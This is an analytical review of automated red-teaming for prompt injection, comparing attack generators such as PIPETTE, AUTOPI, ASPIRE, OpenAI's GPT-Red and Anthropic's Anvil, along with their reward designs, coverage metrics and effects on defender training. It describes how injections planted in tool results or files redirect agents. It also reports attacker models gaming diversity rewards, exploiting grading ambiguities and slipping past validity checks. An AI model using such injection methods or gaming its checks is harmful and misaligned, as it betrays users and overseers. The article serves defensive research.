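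A working attack scores 2 whether its technique is new or already used. A new technique that fails on its first try scores −0.5, even if a slightly better version would have worked. The scoring therefore does little to encourage new techniques once the generator has a reliable one. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, also narrowed to a few strategies when it trained against a single defender.

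Both generators have measures against repetition, but these work on the text of an attack. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable word choice, and the bonus shrinks once its attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that shared few phrases, or whose embeddings (numerical representations of their text) were far apart. According to He and colleagues, they found that the generator could earn these rewards by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text.

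Embeddings are supposed to reflect meaning, and an attack's meaning includes its goal, so a rephrased attack can have a different embedding even if its technique is the same. On the recipe website from the earlier example, a command to mention bananas and a command to recommend a plumber would probably have quite different embeddings, although they work in the same way. Two attempts to promote bananas might have similar embeddings even if one is a command and the other a fake notice from the site's owner. Rewarding distance between embeddings can therefore favor a change of subject over a change of technique.

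He and colleagues adapted the dictionary method from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* to check whether the generators were repeating techniques as well as words. They built a dictionary of up to 32 techniques from each generator's successful attacks, ignoring the attacker's particular goal. A language model graded how fully each dictionary explained the ChatInject attacks, and they rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. If a generator kept finding new techniques that the ChatInject attacks also use, its score should rise as its collection of successful attacks grows.

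RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stalled or fell after the first two of nine measurements. PIPETTE's generator, which the researchers trained to find new techniques, eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77, respectively.

These scores are more informative than those from a dictionary that only grows, because they can fall. The researchers rebuilt the dictionary each time without raising the limit on its size, so many repetitive attacks could displace useful entries. But they also used this kind of score to train PIPETTE's generator, which gives PIPETTE an advantage on this measure. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the grading model's judgments with those of people. The test also covers only one family of attacks, so a generator could have found many techniques that ChatInject doesn't use.

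### Rewarding techniques not yet found

PIPETTE keeps the reward for success and adds another for coverage:

$$\text{coverage reward} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{explained})$$

"Success" is 1 or 0, and "explained" measures how fully the dictionary already accounts for the attack. A failed attack gets no reward, so the generator can't raise its reward by writing nonsense. A successful attack that uses a familiar technique gets almost no extra reward, however unusual its wording. The system regularly adds newly found techniques to the dictionary, and attacks that use them then stop getting the extra reward too.

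Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks did best in all four rows of the table above. Over the four settings, the most successful attack against them broke 15 of 160 tasks, compared with 33 for agents trained on RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 for those trained on PISmith's.

The coverage reward may not be the only reason for PIPETTE's results. Its generator also broke the most training tasks on Qwen3-4B (70.54%) and produced the most attacks (8,299). It worked on twelve tasks at a time, compared with four for the other generators, so it returned to each task about five times during training instead of about twice. That alone could have produced more useful examples. The researchers mention the differences in size and sampling, but they don't test PIPETTE's generator without the coverage reward in this comparison.

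The complete system also trains the defender differently. Before each action, the defender reasons about whether the data contain an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request. An additional reward indicates which words in its response moved it toward the attacker's goal and which toward the user's. The next table compares each model before and after this training. The fixed column gives the average success rate of five attacks, each tested on 420 tasks. The adaptive column gives the success rate of the more successful of two attacks on the same 40 difficult tasks. The last column gives the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the model completes when there is no attack.

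| Model | Fixed attacks that succeed (%) | Adaptive attacks that succeed (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 → 0.5 | – | 61.9 → 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 → 0.4 | 17.5 → 2.5 | 40.2 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7 → 0.5 | 70.0 → 5.0 | 93.8 → 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 → 2.2 | 92.5 → 10.0 | 50.5 → 49.5 |

The changes in the last column are between one and three tasks, so the training reduced these agents' performance on ordinary work little or not at all. The drop in successful attacks is far too large to be sampling error. Under adaptive attack, though, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's request on about 90% of tasks, down from 97.5%.

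The adaptive attacker was fairly weak. It used a four-billion-parameter model, made about 250 attempts per task, and had no instructions for getting around PIPETTE in particular. The researchers acknowledge that a larger budget might break more tasks.

Training on a wide range of attack techniques may also matter less against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, which was trained on hand-designed attacks, let through an average of 0.8% of the fixed attacks on Llama, almost as few as PIPETTE's 0.4%. The stronger adaptive attack broke Meta SecAlign on five of the 40 tasks and PIPETTE on one. This is only weak evidence, because the two defenses differ in much more than their training attacks.

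### Did clustered attacks make a model worse?

In the *AUTOPI* paper, Damianakis and Psounis cite a more worrying result, that adding generated attacks clustered on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The figures come from an earlier paper by the PIPETTE team, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

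The figures are correct, but their description is misleading. The 25.7% is for the unprotected model, while the 30.7% is for a model trained on both fixed attacks and ones generated by RL-Hammer. The comparison doesn't include a model trained the same way on the fixed attacks alone, so it can't show what the generated attacks added. The increase is also only about 21 of 420 tests, with a 95% interval from −1 to 11 points if the two results are treated as separate samples.

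Training lowered the average success rate across five unseen attack families from 33.3% to 19.6%. But those five families include the two templates on which RL-Hammer's attacks clustered. On the unprotected model, attacks from these two families succeeded 27.4% and 41.9% of the time. If training had stopped every attack from these two families and left the other three unchanged, the average would have fallen by 13.9 points, close to the actual drop of 13.7. This fits the researchers' explanation that the model learned to recognize two templates and little else, although other combinations of changes could give the same average.

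The earlier paper also tests the effect of rewarding new techniques more directly. The researchers ran RL-Hammer with and without such a reward and divided each run into five phases. They trained a separate defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it with ChatInject. Without the reward, ChatInject succeeded in 20% of tests against the first defender and 25% against the last. With the reward, its success rate fell from 50% to 20%. That trend is encouraging, but much of the improvement made up for a first defender that was far weaker than the one trained without the reward, and the final defenders were only five percentage points apart.

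The difference is larger between defenders trained on fixed attacks and defenders trained on the varied generated ones. Attacks from the five families succeeded 26.0% of the time against the first group and 4.2% against the second, while an adaptive attack succeeded 50.0% and 17.5% of the time. This shows that replacing a few fixed templates with varied generated attacks helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of using a generator. The 4.2% also warrants some caution, because another of the paper's tables lists the same figure to two decimal places, and the same score for completing users' tasks under attack, for a model trained by a different method.

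### Coverage as a second score

Attack success rate doesn't reveal whether a generator is repeating itself, so Damianakis and Psounis propose reporting coverage beside it. They count a technique as covered if at least one attack that uses it succeeds, and compare attackers on the 34 techniques in their taxonomy.

The paper's attacker, AUTOPI, can follow different search plans. One tries every entry in the taxonomy and then reworks the failures. Another keeps reworking a single existing attack. The table compares these two plans with two other attackers, CtH and PIMiner, on AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates come from runs in which every attacker had roughly the same computing power, while the coverage counts come from runs in which CtH and PIMiner had more.

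| Attacker | Scenarios broken (%) | Techniques with a success (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1 | 21 |
| AUTOPI, reworking one attack | 68.2 | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 | 22 |
| AUTOPI, trying the whole taxonomy | 42.9 | 31 |

A third rival, AutoDojo, also covered 21 techniques but can't attack the hardest group of scenarios. Together, the three rivals covered 28 techniques. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AUTOPI's broad search, but over 99% of CtH's successful attacks appealed to some authority.

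AUTOPI's two plans make the most useful comparison because the rest of the system stays nearly the same. With 529 attempts per scenario, reworking one attack broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, while the broad search broke 42.9% with 31. Reworking one attack would suit a tester who wants to know how easily this agent breaks, and the broad search would suit a developer who wants to know which techniques still work.

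He, Mitra and colleagues (a different team, mostly from Google, led by a different He) found a similar trade-off in *ASPIRE* (2026). Their system has one component that explores untested parts of an agent and another that exploits promising leads. It counts a vulnerability as unique if no earlier success had the same combination of consequence, attack method and entry point.

| Components used | Tests that succeed (%) | Unique vulnerabilities |
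|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only | 45.5 | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0 | 81 |
| Both | 52.4 | 96 |

Exploring found more than three times as many vulnerabilities (81 versus 24), but its success rate was 5.5 points lower. When the exploiting component worked alone, its leads came from an analysis of the agent's tools and data before any attack, so it started with plausible ideas but no proven ones. The experiment therefore doesn't quite compare repeating old successes with trying something new. The same method also counts as a new vulnerability when it enters through a calendar instead of an email, so the 81 vulnerabilities may not involve more techniques than the 24.

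The advantage of using both components is also hard to judge. Each component can propose eight tests per round in the full system. If each had the same limit when it worked alone, the full system could propose twice as many tests, which may explain some of the 15 extra vulnerabilities it found.

ASPIRE's success rates shouldn't be compared with AUTOPI's. ASPIRE chooses the harmful consequence and writes the user request that leads the agent to the attack. A real attacker can choose the goal but usually can't control the user's request. The other attackers in the ASPIRE paper were given fixed requests and succeeded less than 1% of the time, so some of ASPIRE's lead may come from writing the requests itself.

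The choice of measure can change which defense looks best. In a study by Damianakis and Psounis, adding a defense called PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. None of the three defenses tested reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

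### When the search and the score use the same list

AUTOPI searches the same taxonomy that is used to score it, so its high coverage may partly reflect how well it follows that taxonomy. A competing method that produced a technique missing from the taxonomy would get no credit for it.

Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every successful attack from its text alone, without being told which system wrote it or which technique was intended. AUTOPI therefore got no credit just for requesting a technique. In the initial pass through the taxonomy, 73% of AUTOPI's successful attacks showed the sub-technique it had requested.

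Another comparison used equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AUTOPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than the earlier 31 to 22. PIMiner benefits in small samples because its attacks typically combine more techniques. On a second benchmark, with eight successes each, PIMiner led 16.9 to 8.8.

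The last check avoided the taxonomy by measuring the distance between the attacks' embeddings, after masking their goals. Across all scenarios, AUTOPI and PIMiner were about equal with one embedding model, and PIMiner was ahead with another. On scenarios where the benchmark's standard attack failed, AUTOPI was ahead with both. Masking the goals removes one weakness of embedding distance, but rewording an attack can still increase the distance. Overall, AUTOPI seems to find a wider range of attacks on AgentDojo, but its advantage is smaller and less consistent than in the headline figures.

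There is even less evidence for robust targets, because each adaptive attacker broke only four to six scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5. The paper reports up to 400% higher coverage of the taxonomy's six classes, which means five classes compared with one.

Damianakis and Psounis cite other studies to argue that wide coverage makes better training data, but they didn't train a defender on AUTOPI's attacks, so their own results show only which attacks work. A technique that succeeds in one of 900 scenarios counts as much as one that succeeds in hundreds, though a defender may learn very little from the first. PIPETTE's experiments come closer to testing the argument because they include training a defender, but they define a technique differently.

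The permissive threat model described earlier, in which the attacker sees the user's task, also affects how to interpret AUTOPI's coverage. A technique may work only when the attack closely fits that task, which someone who plants text on a public web page can rarely arrange. Coverage therefore shows which techniques can work in conditions that favor the attacker. That may be enough for a developer choosing training data, but it is weak evidence of how many techniques an ordinary attacker could use.

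*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), a study of jailbreaks, introduced this field to the idea of searching for variety on a grid. As Damianakis and Psounis describe it, the system looks for an attack to fill each cell of a hand-made grid, with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other. An attack competes only with others in its own cell, so one very successful style can't displace the others. They call this method a precedent for their coverage measure.

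A grid or taxonomy fixed in advance lets people compare different attackers, but it doesn't reward a generator for finding anything outside the list. PIPETTE's dictionary can add techniques that nobody listed beforehand, but its contents depend on what the generator has already found, so scores from different runs aren't directly comparable.

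## Searching for new attacks within realistic limits

PIPETTE's generator earns an extra reward for techniques it hasn't already used, but GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, does not. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it against models that were learning to resist it at the same time, so a technique stopped earning reward once those models could resist it. To keep the attacks feasible, they also limited which parts of a test the attacker could alter. Within those limits, GPT-Red could write whatever worked.

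In a post about its previous work, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to generate attacks that were both new and successful by splitting the task, with a first step that only generated a wide range of goals. GPT-Red relies more on scale. Its training took about as much computing power as OpenAI recently used for the reinforcement learning stage of a commercial model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

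### Training against opponents that learn

Researchers call this method self-play. In each round, the training program picks a task, such as searching the web for a user, and a defender model to carry it out. It also picks a harmful goal and the place where the attack will go. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one. The program inserts that attack, lets the defender continue, and scores both models. For prompt injection, the scores are roughly

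$$\text{attacker's reward} = \text{valid} \times \text{successful}$$

$$\text{defender's reward} = \text{resisted} \times \text{task completed}$$

where each factor is 1 or 0. A defender that refused everything would resist every attack but earn nothing, because it also has to finish the user's task.

Neither formula includes a term for novelty. The defender's progress pushes the attacker to find new attacks. Suppose one technique works 60% of the time and another 20%. The attacker will favor the first until the defender learns to stop it and its success rate falls to 5%. The second is then more likely to work. In controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to stop a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones later.

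Wallace and colleagues also compared three attackers as sources of training data: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test drafts on the defender, and a model that kept learning through self-play. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The experiment used a fairly small defender and tested only direct injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions, not indirect ones, which sit in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. It shows the value of an attacker that keeps improving, but the defenders' gains could come from stronger attacks as well as from more varied ones.

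### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, the mode collapse described in the previous section. Adding more defenders helped, especially when they resisted different kinds of attack. An invented example with two techniques, P and Q, shows why. The percentages are success rates.

| Attacker's choice | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Average |
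|---|---|---|---|
| Always P | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Always Q | 50% | 45% | 47.5% |
| The better technique for each defender | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |

An attacker that meets only Defender 1 has no reason to use anything except P. One that meets both defenders does best by learning both techniques and working out which defender it is facing. If one technique works nearly everywhere, the attacker has little reason to learn both. For example, if Q succeeded 58% of the time against Defender 1, knowing P as well would add only one percentage point to the attacker's average success rate, so it might never learn P.

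To check that GPT-Red tailored its attacks, the researchers trained an early version against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. Many failed against the others, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence of diverse strategies. But the attacker could instead have tuned the wording of a single technique to each model, since a small change in wording can decide whether an attack works.

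OpenAI judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them and didn't count techniques, so nobody can place GPT-Red on the coverage scale that Damianakis and Psounis use. OpenAI built five test sets from generated direct injections, and three of them come from training runs that each specialized in one kind of attack. Part of the variety in OpenAI's training data may therefore come from pooling several narrow attackers.

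### What the attacker may alter

For indirect injections, GPT-Red can change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. It can't change privileged material, such as a user's file of standing instructions for the agent, or how a tool works. The test tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training tasks for agents, which include browsing, email, calendars and programming, so the surrounding work resembles the agent's normal use.

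Ordinary programs and language models check each attack, for example for its length or whether its format matches what the tool would really return. An attack that fails a check gets no credit, even if it would have fooled the defender. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject conversations that no plausible user would have, and requests that already contain the harmful content and ask only for something like a translation. GPT-Red can also attack with images. If an image replaces a document, it must still contain the facts the user asked for.

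These rules mostly ensure that attacks are feasible. The check on jailbreak conversations also makes them look somewhat more natural, but GPT-Red isn't designed to produce a representative sample of the attacks found on the web. Most of those attacks are weak, so a representative sample would have taught the defenders very little.

Wallace and colleagues call their checks highly effective, but they base this on inspecting examples and give no error rate. The error rate matters because reinforcement learning tends to find whatever the checks let through. If invalid attacks always fool the defender and the checks miss one in ten, cheating succeeds 10% of the time. Valid attacks succeed more often than that against a weak defender, but only 4% of the time against a defender that stops 96% of them, so cheating becomes the better strategy. The checks therefore need to become stricter as the defenders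 improve.

One set of generated direct injections consists of short prompts that exploit ambiguities in the defender's instructions or in the automatic scoring. Prompts that succeed this way may be of no use to a real attacker.

### Where the test favors the attacker

GPT-Red usually has access to the user's latest message and the original content it is about to alter. It can query the defender repeatedly, and it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did in response, along with the probability the defender assigned to each word of its output. Someone who plants text on a public web page normally has none of this information. They may not find out that an attack worked until stolen data arrives.

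Repeated queries are the most realistic of these advantages. Anyone can open an account with a public AI agent and practice attacks on it, though this costs some money and the developer may notice. The probabilities and the defender's private reasoning are much harder for an outsider to get.

In other ways GPT-Red is more restricted than a real attacker. It doesn't choose its victim or where its text will appear, and it can't spread an attack over several web pages or follow up with an email. But OpenAI's tests leave out the safeguards a finished product would have around the model, and Wallace and colleagues say this makes the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. These rates measure how easily the model itself is fooled under conditions that mostly favor the attacker.

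### Comparison with human testers

The 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge was a public contest in which people attacked AI agents through the data the agents read. Entrants had to make an agent do something harmful without its final answer revealing it. OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the contest, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against the same model, GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post accompanying the paper, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

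Testing attacks on the defender accounts for part of that result. GPT-5.5, a general model not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the human entrants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could test drafts on the defender. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of queries, so its training helped too. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would not produce.

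GPT-Red also did well outside the contest, in ten data-theft scenarios against a programming agent. It matched GPT-5.5 on the easy scenarios and kept making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled. Each attacker had three runs.

The most realistic test involved an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and practiced on a close simulation of it. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three assigned goals: cutting an item's price to the minimum, ordering an expensive item and selling it cheaply, and canceling another customer's order. This shows that attacks found in simulation can work on a system in use. However, a criminal would first have had to build the simulation, and a test on one vending machine is weak evidence of how often attacks would transfer to other systems.

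### What training on the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to harden GPT-5.6. The table combines results from the paper and the post, converted to the share of attacks that succeed.

| Test | Attacks that succeed against GPT-5.6 (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05 |
| One class of direct injection that GPT-Red discovered | 4.1 |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the contest scenarios | Under 4 |
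| Held-out indirect attacks, datasets and domain | 11 to just under 50 |
| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | 0 |

The figures range from zero to nearly half. The fourth row is the hardest test of whether the training generalizes. For this test, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each domain (such as web search) and the whole domain of programming agents out of training. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say keep any model from a perfect score on some tests. Even so, GPT-5.6 remained quite vulnerable to strong attacks in unfamiliar settings.

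The contest row isn't directly comparable with the 84% above, because it gives the average share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded. With repeated attempts, the share of scenarios broken could be well above 4%. GPT-5.6 improved steadily on its predecessors in this test, where all the models faced the same attacker.

In most of these tests, GPT-Red also generated both the training attacks and the test attacks, the same problem that AIMED raised in the malware study. The contest test is much harder than a replay because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had already trained against GPT-Red's attacks, while the strongest opponent in GPT-Red's own training was GPT-5.5.

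The human attacks provide an independent check, and GPT-5.6 withstood all of them, including one whose grade a person had to correct. But the attackers could not revise their attacks for GPT-5.6, and people had already failed against GPT-5.1 in 87% of the scenarios.

GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9% of the direct injection attacks in the table's second row, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. How much of this improvement is due to GPT-Red is less clear, since the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also been training on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the post. OpenAI says that the hardening left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities intact and did not work by making it refuse legitimate requests.

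GPT-6 Sol, a later model, is still weaker against indirect injections than direct ones. It failed on 2.87% of indirect injections and 0.01% of direct ones, according to OpenAI's October figures, reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). An agent that reads thousands of untrusted pages could meet many attacks, so a failure rate of nearly 3% would still matter if attackers' injections were as good as those in the test set.

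### Did real attackers use the new attacks?

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post compares GPT-Red's attacks with what real attackers did afterwards. The closest evidence is that other researchers independently found the class of direct injection mentioned above at about the same time, so people without GPT-Red can evidently find it. This doesn't show whether criminals would find it or want to use it.

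Some of the attacks GPT-Red found later have no known counterpart in the wild. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI observed no effect from them outside simulations.

This absence is only weak evidence so far. Google scanned the web and found few injections as sophisticated as those researchers had published the year before, so real attackers may be far behind researchers. Also, if OpenAI fixes a weakness before anyone else finds it, attackers have little reason to use it against OpenAI's models, and a correct prediction will look irrelevant. A fairer test would be to look for the same techniques in attacks on other companies' models, which weren't trained on data from GPT-Red.

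### Anthropic's Anvil and Google's restricted search

In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated attacker built on its Claude models that looks for weaknesses in the safeguards of AI systems. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report in the Chinese press by 智东西, gives the company's comparisons with human testers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests and tied in the other. In one bug bounty program for a biosecurity safeguard, human testers had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, with weaker ones for three more.

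In another test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. This ratio is very uncertain because each figure is based on a single leak. If every request had the same independent chance of success, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 6 to about 9,000. Anvil's advantage is very probably real, but the figure of 235 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

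These comparisons all measure severity and speed, not novelty, and a few techniques could have produced all 23 wins. Zorz raised the same possibility about large collections of successful injections.

A search can succeed often and still miss many weaknesses. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker that could choose any technique broke 40% of scenarios, while one that kept to a single technique broke 64%. If both faced the same scenarios, the first attacker missed a weakness it was allowed to exploit in at least 24% of them.

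GPT-Red may have similar gaps. Wallace and colleagues say it follows guidance about which strategy to use, so OpenAI could run the same check by assigning it one technique at a time. This would combine GPT-Red's ability to refine an attack with the systematic coverage of a taxonomy like AUTOPI's.

### The developer's blind spots

In all these systems, the developer's own attacker may overlook the same things as the developer. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models. OpenAI staff designed the tasks and the rules about what it could alter, and language models did some of the judging. If models in this family never generate a certain type of attack, GPT-Red won't try it and GPT-5.6 won't train on it. If a judge fails to recognize a type of harm, attacks that cause it earn no reward, and GPT-Red will learn to stop producing them.

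OpenAI knows of some gaps, since Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks. The unknown gaps are more worrying, and some evidence of them comes from outside OpenAI. The security company PromptArmor generates attacks from chains of events that it has observed in real attacks. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successes against the most advanced models of every provider, and says that it is the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that result. Even if the result is right, a success doesn't prove that the developer's own attacker would have missed the same weakness, because the developer may have known of it and failed to fix it.

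However, internal attackers do find attacks their developers didn't know about. OpenAI shipped a security update for its Atlas browser agent after internal automated testing uncovered a new class of injection. GPT-Red's success in the contest scenarios shows it can also handle situations designed by other people. And if GPT-5.6 had inherited large blind spots from its training partner, one might expect at least a few of the replayed human attacks to succeed.

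That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the people in the contest had their own limits and were attacking other models. GPT-Red's higher success rate also doesn't show that it broke every scenario people broke. It failed in 16% of the contest scenarios, and people succeeded in 13%, so the share that only people broke could be anywhere from 0% to 13%, depending on how much the two sets of successes overlap. A developer worried about blind spots needs to know this overlap more than either total.

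Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many animals they have never caught, and a tester can borrow the method for weaknesses. If one search finds *a* weaknesses, an independent search finds *b*, and *m* are common to both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Suppose an automated attacker finds 40 weaknesses and human testers find 20, with 16 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 20 / 16 = 50, and the two searches have found 44 between them, so about six remain. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent. If there were thirty more weaknesses that neither search could find, the estimate would still be six, because none of the three counts would change. Two attackers built from the same model would share more blind spots than a model and a person do, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that few weaknesses remain.

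Developers bring in outsiders, whose blind spots should differ at least somewhat from the developers' own. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report, includes independent external testing for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Public contests also continue. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking the leading companies' models.

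OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, and *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considers it too dangerous to release. This keeps criminals from using a capable attack model, but it also prevents outside researchers from running GPT-Red on other companies' models or measuring how much the attacks it finds overlap with those the researchers have found themselves.
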